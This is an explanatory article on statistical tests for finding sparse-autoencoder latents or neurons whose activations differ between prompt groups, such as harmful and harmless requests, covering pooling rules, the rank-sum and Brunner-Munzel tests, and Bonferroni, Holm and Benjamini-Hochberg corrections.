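# Statistical tests for finding features that separate prompt groups in model activations

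## What does a search for separating features compare?

A search for separating features statistically compares a language model's internal activity on two sets of prompts. For example, a researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, records thousands of internal quantities for every prompt, and picks out those whose values differ between the sets. The method is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its internal workings. Researchers have used it to look for the parts of a model involved in refusal, task failure, step-by-step reasoning and tone. The search produces a list of candidates, often ranked, and most of the difficulty is in judging how far to trust it.

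### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each of its layers computes new numbers for every token. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) searched the activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards. The model has 12 layers and passes 768 numbers per token from each layer to the next, so a 20-token prompt gives 15,360 of these numbers at a single layer.

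In this literature, "neuron" often loosely means one coordinate of the activation vector, such as number 412 of 768, read at every token of the prompt. Neurons are the obvious thing to compare between two sets of prompts, but a single neuron is often active on several unrelated kinds of text. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly perpendicular. Each coordinate would then mix contributions from many concepts.

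Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active components, the latents, out of many thousands. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. For an activation vector $x$, their SAE computes

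$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and $d_i$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert$. The penalty keeps most latents at exactly zero on any given token. In the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

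In the largest SAE from the same work, roughly 65% of the latents were not active once in a sample of ten million tokens, so a researcher may be testing many latents that never activate. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the latents may miss up to 35% of it. A difference between two prompt groups in the unexplained part will not show up in any latent.

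Many papers call SAE latents "features". From here on, "feature" means any single coordinate that a researcher tests, whether a neuron or an SAE latent.

### From many tokens to one number

A feature has a value on every token, but the search compares prompts, so the researcher has to reduce each feature's values over a prompt to one number, called its pooled activation. The result depends on the pooling method. If a feature takes the values 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 2, 0, 0 on an eight-token prompt, its maximum is 6, its mean is 1 and its sum is 8. Appending eight more tokens on which the feature is zero halves the mean but doesn't change the maximum or the sum.

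| Pooling rule | Eight tokens | With eight zeros appended |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the last three tokens | 0.67 | 0 |
| Firing frequency (share of tokens above zero) | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The maximum keeps a latent's strongest activation in a prompt and discards how often and where the latent was active. It suits concepts that appear on only a few tokens, because a mean would dilute them with neutral ones. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this reason, treating the presence of a strong activation as more informative than the average context. However, a single stray token can determine a prompt's value. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) also chose the maximum in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, partly to make the result less sensitive to text length.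 Length can still affect the result, because extra tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, many latents will have higher maxima on them for that reason alone.

Mean pooling weights every token equally, so a brief but strong signal shrinks as the prompt grows, and the signal's position is lost. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) searched for hazard-related latents in models that design and fold proteins. They averaged over all of a protein's building blocks and acknowledged that this discards spatial information. Firing frequency measures how widely a latent fires across a text, regardless of how strongly. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study of the data that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) computed both the maximum and the firing frequency because a latent can be strong at one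 point of a text or weakly present throughout.

Last-token pooling uses the only position with access to the whole prompt, since each token's activations can draw only on that token and the ones before it (*Follow the Features*, 2026). This suits properties of the prompt as a whole, such as whether the model is about to refuse. It works poorly for a latent that is active on a particular word, because that latent has usually returned to zero by the end of the prompt. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compromised by averaging over the last three tokens of prompts that were about 15 to 25 tokens long.

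Comparisons of pooling rules have not found one that is consistently best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored texts for environmental, social and governance content, and found last-token pooling best for environmental content and the maximum best for the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC (the probability that a random prompt from one group has a higher value than a random prompt from the other, with ties counting half). But that test used directions fitted at the last token, which favoured last-token pooling. *Follow the Features*, which uses latents to select training examples, found only a slight advantage for the last token over the mean. These results don't establish which rule is best for tests on single latents. Because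 trying five rules and reporting the one that finds the most differences amounts to running five searches, it is safer to choose the rule before seeing results, based on what one expects the concept to look like.

### The table and the running example

After pooling, the data form a table with one row per prompt and one column per feature, plus a label that assigns each row to a prompt group. In the GPT-2 audit, the table had 300 rows and 24,576 columns and took up about 28 megabytes. Running the model and recording the activations took about ten minutes on a laptop. Each prompt was a sentence to complete with the right name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ..."). The labels recorded whether the model succeeded, rather than anything about the prompt's content, giving one group of 61 failures and another of 239 successes.

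The worked examples use an SAE with 16,384 latents and two prompt groups, harmful and harmless requests. The number of prompts in each group depends on the question. With 100 prompts per group, the table has 200 rows and about 3.3 million entries, most of them zero or close to it if the latents are as sparse as usual.

Such tables have far more columns than rows. Examining 16,384 latents and reporting the most striking one is different from testing a single latent chosen in advance for a good reason, as in an ordinary experiment.

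### Null hypothesis, p-value and false positive

In a small example with four prompts per group, one column of the table holds a latent's pooled activations, which are 5, 6, 7 and 9 on the harmful prompts and 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the harmless ones. The means are 6.75 and 1.5, a difference of 5.25. With only eight values, this difference may be less convincing than it looks.

The null hypothesis is that the feature does not differ between the groups. The precise meaning of "does not differ" depends on the test. One convenient version is that the labels are arbitrary, so any four of the eight values were equally likely to be in the harmful group. There are 70 ways to choose four values out of eight, and only two of them give a difference in means of 5.25 or more in either direction. One is the grouping that occurred, and the other puts the four high values in the harmless group. The p-value is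 the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is 2/70, or about 0.029.

By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

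A false positive is a feature that passes the threshold although its null hypothesis holds. For one test at the 0.05 threshold, the risk is at most 5%, but false positives accumulate over many tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) warns against reading uncorrected p-values in an analysis with 60 tests, where chance would give about three false positives if every null hypothesis held. In the running example, the same threshold would give up to 16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819. With few prompts and many latents, even perfect separation is easy to find by chance. The clean split above, with every harmful prompt higher than every harmless one, is one of 70 equally likely arrangements, so chance would produce it in up to about 234 of the 16,384 latents. The true figure would be lower because a latent that is zero on all eight prompts cannot separate them.

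### The recipe

Most searches start by running a two-group test on the values of each feature to get one p-value per feature. The test is usually either the rank-sum test (also called the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test), which compares the groups by the ranks of their values, or Welch's t-test, which compares their means without assuming that the groups have equal variance.

The next step is to correct for the number of tests, which in effect makes the threshold stricter. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features declared significant. Holm's method is stricter and limits the probability of making even one false discovery. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred Holm because they planned to read every remaining latent by hand, and false leads would waste time. Their correction reduced 24,576 latents to 146.

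A statistically significant difference can still be trivial, because with enough prompts even a tiny difference gets a low p-value. Bhalla and colleagues chose not to rank by their test statistic by default, since large groups can raise it even when the effect is small in practice. The researcher therefore also sets a minimum effect size. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large.

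The remaining features are few enough to inspect. For SAE latents, this usually means reading the texts on which each latent is most active, along with a label written by another language model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a model write such labels from ten phrases on which the latent was active and ten on which it was not. Inspection reveals things that no p-value can. In the GPT-2 audit, for example, the top latent turned out to follow the word "keys".

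Biologists use the same procedure in gene-expression analysis, where the columns are genes, the rows are tissue samples, and the groups might be patients and healthy people. The GPT-2 audit also uses their customary volcano plot, which shows effect size against significance. The analogy is limited because a gene is the same in every laboratory, while latent 17,491 exists only in one particular SAE. Another SAE trained on the same model will divide up the activations differently.

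### Recipes in real use

Researchers combine these steps in different ways, and some leave steps out. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) report in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that practitioners rank latents by correlations, by differences in group means or by tests on each latent. The data-analysis toolkit of Jiang and colleagues needs no test. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier forum version of that work, compares latents to tags on a text. The toolkit counts how much more often each tag occurs in one set of documents than in the other.

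| Study | Groups | Features | Pooling | Test and correction | Effect size or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Olson | Hazardous and benign proteins | 12,288 latents | Mean | Mann-Whitney, BH at 0.05 | AUROC |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Failed and successful trials | 24,576 latents | Mean of last three tokens | Welch's t, Holm at 0.05 | Cohen's d |
| Ma and colleagues | Reasoning and non-reasoning text | All latents of an SAE | Maximum | None for the selection | Top 100 by Cohen's d |
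| Jiang and colleagues | Two or more sets of documents | 65,536 latents | Active or not in the document | None | Difference in frequency |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Examples inside and outside a topic cluster | Clusters of latents | Firing frequency above a threshold | Welch statistic; same sign in both halves of the data | Smaller of the two half-data effects |

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) compares summary measures of activations rather than single features. It uses the Mann-Whitney test with the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction, along with a Cohen's d computed on ranks. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) computes the raw difference in means for each latent, then compares the largest difference with the largest ones found under random labels.

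Ranking features without a statistical test can be a reasonable way to generate ideas, and Ma and colleagues use their ranking only to choose candidates for much stricter checks. But a ranking alone can't rule out chance, because there would be a top hundred features even if the labels were assigned at random.

The results also depend on which measure the search uses. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a search on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that first ranked latents by how much more often they were among the 100 most active on refused prompts than on benign ones. One of the top latents was among the 100 most active on 69% of the refused prompts and 41% of the benign ones, but its activation was hardly any stronger on the refused prompts. Used as a yes-or-no signal, being in the top 100 gives an AUROC of 0.64 for this latent, where 0.5 is chance.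 Of 13 latents that had passed an earlier validation, six were active more often on refused prompts but slightly more strongly on benign ones, so ranking by frequency and by mean activation would have assigned them to opposite groups. The search then moved to a filter that included Cohen's d.

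## How does the rank-sum test work, and why rank the activations?

The rank-sum test uses only the order of a feature's pooled activations. Wilcoxon published it in 1945. Mann and Whitney (1947) worked out the distribution of an equivalent statistic, U, in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*.

### From activations to a rank sum

Suppose a latent has pooled activations of 0, 0, 1.2 and 3.0 on four harmful prompts (group A), and 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 on four harmless ones (group B). The researcher sorts all eight values together from lowest to highest, ignoring the group labels. A value's rank is its position in this list. The five zeros are tied for positions 1 to 5, so each gets the average of those positions, 3.

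| Value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | A |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The ranks of group A add up to 3 + 3 + 7 + 8 = 21. The ranks of eight values always total 36, so group B's sum of 15 adds no new information.

To get U, the researcher subtracts the smallest rank sum that group A could have had. With $n_A$ prompts in group A and $R_A$ as its rank sum,

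$$U=R_A-\frac{n_A(n_A+1)}{2}=21-10=11 .$$

U also counts pairs. Of all the pairs made of one prompt from A and one from B, U is the number in which the A prompt has the higher value, plus half the number of ties. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, shows this using the fact that a value's rank in the merged list equals its rank within its own group plus the number of values from the other group that lie below it, with ties counting half. In the example, 1.2 and 3.0 each exceed all four values in B, which gives 8. Each zero in A ties with three zeros in B and is below 0.4, so each contributes 1.5. The total is again 11.

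There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and dividing U by that number gives the AUROC, which here is 11/16, or about 0.69. The rank-sum test and the AUROC are therefore calculated from the same U. Yu and Olson reported both in their search for hazard-related latents. At the layer where the search worked best, about 340 latents passed the corrected test, and the best of them had an AUROC of about 0.82.

### From U to a p-value

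If the labels are arbitrary, U should be close to half the number of pairs. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives U a mean of $n_An_B/2$ and a variance of $n_An_B(N+1)/12$ under this null hypothesis when there are no ties, where $n_B$ is the number of prompts in group B and $N=n_A+n_B$. In the example, the mean is 8 and the variance is 12.

Ties reduce the variance, because tied values contribute the same rank whichever group they fall in. If $t_k$ is the number of values in the $k$-th set of ties, the corrected variance is

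$$\sigma_U^2=\frac{n_An_B}{12}\left[(N+1)-\sum_k\frac{t_k^3-t_k}{N(N-1)}\right].$$

The five tied zeros contribute $5^3-5=120$ to the tie correction, which reduces the variance from 12 to about 9.14, so the standard deviation is 3.02. U is 3 above its mean, or 0.99 standard deviations. The normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.32.

With so few prompts, the exact p-value is easy to calculate and more reliable than the normal approximation. Of the 70 possible groupings, 30 put U at least 3 away from its mean, so the exact p-value is 30/70, or 0.43. Mann and Whitney found that the distribution of U is almost normal with eight values per group, but they assumed continuous data, which has no ties. Many ties make the approximation less accurate.

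The tie correction is large for sparse latents. If a latent is zero on a share $f$ of all the prompts and its other values are distinct, the correction multiplies the variance by roughly $1-f^3$. At 90% zeros, the variance falls to 27% of its uncorrected value, so omitting the correction nearly halves the z-score and can hide real differences. *Assumptions and testing* (2015), a statistics blog post, describes a 1999 comparison of 11 software packages that sometimes gave different results for the test, mainly because they handled ties differently. If a latent is zero on every prompt, its corrected variance is zero and the test gives no usable p-value.

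### Why discard the actual values?

If the largest value in group A were 300 instead of 3.0, its rank would still be 8, and U, the AUROC and the p-value would not change. The difference between the group means would rise from 0.95 to 75.2, but Welch's t statistic would fall from 1.33 to 1.00, because the outlier increases the estimated standard error by a larger factor than the difference in means. A single unusual prompt can therefore create a huge difference in means or hide a real one, and maximum pooling makes such prompts more likely.

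Ranks also make the choice of scale irrelevant. Taking logarithms of a latent's activations (after adding 1, to keep the zeros) changes the result of a t-test but leaves every rank the same. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, gives an example with four levels of improvement after therapy and 10,000 people per group. Welch's t-test gives a p-value above 0.999 when the levels are coded as 1, 2, 3 and 4, but 0.005 when the lowest level is coded as 0 instead. The rank-sum test gives the same result under both codings. A simple change of units, such as multiplying all of a latent's activations by ten, affects neither test.

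Discarding the values loses little statistical power. Statisticians measure the loss by asymptotic relative efficiency, which compares the sample sizes at which two tests have equal power to detect a small difference in large samples. For normally distributed data, Mood (1954), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, found that the efficiency of the rank-sum test relative to the t-test is 3/π, or about 0.95, so a t-test on 95 prompts is about as powerful as a rank-sum test on 100. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the efficiency never drops below 0.864 for any continuous distribution, provided that one group's distribution is a shifted copy of the other's. Hallin, Verdebout and Swan (2013), in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π result"*, note that the efficiency has no upper limit.

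These guarantees fit neurons better than SAE latents. A neuron's values may well shift up or down as a whole between groups. A latent that is zero on most prompts cannot shift this way, because the zeros would have to move too. Instead, the latent is usually nonzero on more prompts in one group, or has higher values there when it is nonzero.

Researchers tend to choose the rank-sum test because it assumes little about the data. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* cites the test's robustness to non-normal data and its suitability for small groups, which had 30 prompts each in that study. Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence Intervals of the Mann-Whitney Parameter*, add that the test works on both ordered categories and continuous measurements and is simple to explain.

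### The case for a t-test

The t-test is much less sensitive to oddly shaped distributions when there are many prompts, because the mean of a large sample is approximately normal even when the individual values are not. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, argues for this reason that t-tests should be the norm in large medical studies. He simulated pairs of skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians, but standard deviations that differed by 10%. With 1,000 observations per group, Welch's t-test rejected its null hypothesis about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. The rank-sum test rejected 99% of the time for one family of distributions and 28% for another.

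In the first family, the probability that a value from one group exceeded a value from the other was 56%, and the rank-sum test correctly detected this. But someone using it to compare means would have drawn the wrong conclusion. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* simulated scales with three to six possible values and groups of 10 to 100, and also favoured t-tests.

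Means are also useful for SAE latents because the SAE's reconstruction is a weighted sum of latent directions. With mean or last-token pooling, the difference in a latent's mean activation between the groups therefore gives its contribution to the difference between their average reconstructions. A difference in ranks doesn't give this contribution. With maximum pooling, the difference in means doesn't either, because the maxima of different latents can come from different tokens.

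However, Fagerland studied smooth distributions with a skewness of at most 4, and rare latents are much more skewed. A latent that is 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a skewness of nearly 10, and in a group of 200 prompts, only about two would have a nonzero value. Searching thousands of latents also relies on very small p-values, which come from the far tails, where the normal approximation is least accurate. For rare latents, 200 prompts per group is therefore too small a sample for the argument for t-tests to hold.

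### Which null hypothesis?

The rank-sum test can reject even when two groups have the same median. Textbooks and guides, including *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, often present it as a comparison of medians, which is wrong in general and useless for sparse latents. Suppose a latent is active on 40% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Both medians are zero, yet the AUROC is about 0.67 and a moderately large sample will give a tiny p-value. Karch simulated two distributions with the same median but different shapes, and the test's rejection rate approached 100% as the groups grew.

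The p-value is valid under the null hypothesis that the two groups have identical distributions. Mann and Whitney stated the null hypothesis this way, and the variance formula depends on it because the formula treats group A's ranks as a random draw from the merged list. But the test cannot detect every difference between distributions. If two groups have the same centre and differ only in spread, the AUROC can be exactly 0.5, and more prompts will not help the test detect the difference.

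Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, concludes from this that the traditional hypothesis is mistaken and that the test really concerns whether the AUROC is 0.5. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test*, are more permissive and allow the same p-value to be used for several hypotheses, each with its own assumptions. According to Karch, reading the result as a test of AUROC = 0.5 requires assuming that the distributions are identical whenever the AUROC is 0.5.

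Grendár is right about what the test can detect, and his hypothesis is the relevant one for finding features that separate the groups, but the usual p-value is not calibrated for it. In his simulation, he drew 1,000 values per group from two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The estimated AUROC centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0155, whereas the usual formula gives 0.0129. A test that uses the smaller figure will reject about 10% of the time at the 0.05 threshold, even though neither group tends to have higher values.

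Strict thresholds make the mismatch worse. Dividing 0.05 by the 16,384 latents in the running example gives a threshold of about 3 in a million. At that threshold, the same error in the standard deviation makes false alarms more than 30 times as frequent as intended. Such differences in spread are plausible for neurons, since a varied set of harmless requests may produce more variable activations than a narrow set of harmful ones.

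Unequal group sizes can worsen the problem or offset it. Karch gave one group twice as many observations as the other and either four times or a quarter of the variance, and found an error rate of about 9% that did not improve with more data. His text says this happened when the larger group had the larger variance. The large-sample variance formula gives about 3% for that case and 9% when the smaller group has the larger variance, so the reported figure probably belongs to the second case. The risk is greatest when the smaller group has the more widely spread values, which may well be true when a researcher compares a few dozen failures with several hundred successes.

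### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test keeps the estimated AUROC but takes its variance from the data instead of assuming identical distributions. It relates to the rank-sum test roughly as Welch's t-test relates to Student's. For each prompt in A, the researcher counts the prompts in B with a lower value, ties counting half, and does the same for each prompt in B. If $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the sample variances of these counts, the test statistic is

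$$W=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12}{s},\qquad s^2=\frac{s_A^2}{n_An_B^2}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_A^2n_B}.$$

In the small example, the counts are 1.5, 1.5, 4 and 4 for group A, and 1, 1, 1 and 2 for group B. They give $s\approx0.19$ and $W\approx0.98$, close to the rank-sum test's 0.99. The two tests give different results when the groups' spreads differ. The p-value comes from a t-distribution or, for groups smaller than about ten, from reshuffling the labels and recomputing W each time.

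In Karch's simulations, the false positive rate of the Brunner-Munzel test never exceeded 6% at the 0.05 threshold, while that of the rank-sum test ranged from about 3% to 10%, even in the largest samples. The two tests had similar power on average. But activations are usually skewed, and with skewed data the rank-sum test had up to 10 percentage points more power in some conditions.

Karch recommends Brunner-Munzel as the default for psychologists, but it is less suited to searching thousands of latents. According to Oku, it is already inaccurate at a threshold of 0.005, which is over a thousand times looser than 0.05/16,384. It also fails when a feature separates the groups perfectly, and those are the features the search is meant to find. In that case the counts have no variance, so $s$ is zero and W is undefined unless the researcher substitutes an arbitrary small number.

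Oku describes a newer alternative, the C² test, which uses a better variance estimate and remains accurate at a significance level of 0.005 with at least 15 observations per group. When the groups separate perfectly, the test statistic is set to the size of the smaller group. A cautious researcher could screen latents with the rank-sum test and keep only those that are also significant under the C² test.

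### Latents that are mostly zero

If a latent is zero on 90% of the prompts in each group, 81% of the cross-group pairs used to compute U are ties. Most of the remaining pairs contain one active and one inactive prompt, and the active prompt ranks higher no matter how strong its activation is. The test therefore mainly compares how often the latent fires in the two groups.

A short calculation makes this precise. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of prompts in each group on which the latent is active. Let $w$ be the AUROC among active prompts only. Then

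$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_A-p_B)+p_Ap_B\left(w-\tfrac12\right).$$

The second term depends on how often the latent fires and the third on how strongly. When the latent rarely fires in either group, the product $p_Ap_B$ is tiny, so the third term is close to zero. If the latent fires on 10% of prompts in each group, and fires more strongly on every active harmful prompt than on any active harmless one, the AUROC is only 0.505. With 100 prompts per group, the rank-sum test gives a p-value of 0.81. The same test on only the 20 active prompts gives an exact p-value of about 0.00001.

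When a latent takes only two values, the rank-sum test becomes a comparison of two proportions. This follows because the test with ties is equivalent to a chi-square test for trend, according to StatsDirect's software manual, *Mann-Whitney U Test*. *Assumptions and testing* discusses a data set with many ties, on rats balancing on a rotating cylinder, in which 19 of the 24 values were identical. The original analysts had rejected the t-test as obviously unsuitable, but according to the post, a rank test is not very attractive there either.

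A two-part test compares the frequency and strength of activation separately. The first part compares the share of prompts in each group on which the latent is active, giving a standardised difference $z_1$. The second part applies the rank-sum test to the active prompts only, giving $z_2$. If the two groups have identical activation distributions, $z_1^2+z_2^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$.

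The table applies both tests to three invented latents, with 100 prompts per group.

| Active in A | Active in B | Values when active | AUROC | Rank-sum p | Two-part p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | Same in both groups | 0.60 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 10 | All higher in A | 0.505 | 0.81 | 0.0008 |
| 60 | 50 | Lower in A in two of three pairs | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

For the first latent, the rank-sum test does better because the two-part test loses some power by also testing for a difference in strength, which doesn't exist here. The rank-sum test does not detect the other two latents. In the last row, harmful prompts activate the latent more often but more weakly, and the two effects cancel. Six latents in the Gemma-2-2B search showed a similar pattern.

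The second part of the two-part test has almost no data if a latent is active on only two or three prompts per group. A small combined p-value also doesn't show which part produced it or in which direction, so the researcher needs to report the result and direction of each part. And a latent like the second one separates harmful from harmless requests poorly, because it is inactive on 90% of them. Whether it counts as a discovery depends on whether the researcher is looking for features that separate all prompts or features that behave differently when they are active.

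### Matched prompts and the signed-rank test

All of these tests treat the two groups as unrelated. Researchers can instead write prompts in pairs that differ only in the property of interest, such as "How do I pick the lock on my own door?" and "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" Much of a feature's variation comes from topic, length and wording. The two prompts in a pair share these, so comparing activations within pairs removes that variation.

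*Choosing statistical test* recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data of this kind. The researcher subtracts the harmless value from the harmful one in each pair, drops any differences of zero, ranks the rest by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive differences. Here are seven pairs:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.1 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
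| Harmless | 4.6 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rank of absolute difference | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The ranks of the positive differences sum to 27, and the only negative difference has rank 1. The null hypothesis is that the labels within each pair are arbitrary, so each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. That makes 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns of signs. Four of them are at least this lopsided, counting both directions, so the p-value is 4/128, or about 0.03. The rank-sum test ignores the pairing and gives a p-value of about 0.8 on the same 14 values.

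The two results are compatible because the latent rises slightly but consistently when a request becomes harmful, while it varies much more between topics. Its AUROC is only 0.55, so no single cutoff would separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A significant signed-rank test is evidence that the feature responds to the change within pairs, but little evidence that it separates the groups.

For a sparse latent, most pairs have a zero on both sides and drop out, so far fewer pairs may count than the researcher wrote. If only the direction of each difference is trustworthy, the sign test counts positive and negative differences without ranking them. Pairing is worth using only if the pairs are closely matched. Yu and Olson matched their hazardous and benign proteins by length, giving 275 pairs, but tested them as two unrelated groups. Length alone probably explains little of a latent's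 variation, so they may have lost little by ignoring the pairing.

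## How are thousands of p-values corrected?

Without a correction, chance alone could produce about 819 false positives among the 16,384 latents in the running example. If 384 latents truly differ and the test detects them all, the other 16,000 still add about 800 false positives, so about two thirds of the flagged latents are false positives.

### Avoiding any false discovery

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery across a set of tests (the family). For ten independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 threshold, it is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and for 16,384 such tests it is practically 100%.

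The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold $\alpha$ by the number of tests, $m$. In the running example, a latent counts as a discovery only if its p-value is at most $0.05/16{,}384\approx3.05\times10^{-6}$, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha=0.05$. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of producing a false discovery. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most $m\times\alpha/m=\alpha$. This holds however the tests depend on one another (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). If they are independent, Šidák's formula $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$ gives a slightly looser cutoff, here $3.13\times10^{-6}$.

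Holm's method keeps Bonferroni's guarantee and can find more features. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its cutoff. Every feature before that point is significant. To see why the looser cutoffs are safe, suppose that $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. By Bonferroni's argument, their p-values all exceed $\alpha/m_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When they do, the procedure accepts at most $m-m_0$ features, all with real differences, before it reaches the first true null hypothesis. The cutoff there is at most $\alpha/m_0$, so the procedure stops before making a false discovery.

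Holm's method accepts every feature that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, but the gain is small when discoveries are a small fraction of the tests. In the GPT-2 audit, which tested 24,576 latents, 146 discoveries raised Holm's cutoff from $2.03\times10^{-6}$ to only $2.05\times10^{-6}$. Even in a regression of house prices on only 279 predictors, Hemerik found the same 36 significant with both methods.

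### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A researcher who wants a list of several hundred candidates may accept a few wrong ones. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed an error rate for this situation in 1995. If a search declares $R$ features significant and $V$ of them are false discoveries, the false discovery rate (FDR) is

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repetitions of the search, and the 1 in the denominator makes the false share zero when the list is empty.

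Their procedure (BH) sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $i$-th smallest a threshold of $i\alpha/m$. The researcher finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then declares the corresponding feature significant, along with every feature that has a smaller p-value. The table shows BH and Holm applied to ten p-values at the 5% level.

| Rank | p-value | BH line | BH-adjusted p | Holm cutoff | Holm-adjusted p |
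|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.0056 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.0063 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.0071 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.0100 | 0.205 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.286 | 0.0125 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.040 | 0.563 | 0.0167 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.045 | 0.678 | 0.0250 | 1 |
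| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.0500 | 1 |

Without a correction, six features would be significant. Holm's method stops at 0.011 and keeps one feature. BH keeps five, because 0.024 is the largest p-value below its own threshold. The five include the feature with p = 0.011, although that p-value is above its threshold of 0.010.

BH chooses the longest list of features whose estimated false share is at most 5%. With a cutoff of 0.011, ten true null hypotheses would produce 10 × 0.011 = 0.11 false positives on average. Two features pass this cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.11/2, or 5.5%. Five features pass a cutoff of 0.024, so the estimate is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. The longer list has more expected false positives, but they make up a smaller share of it.

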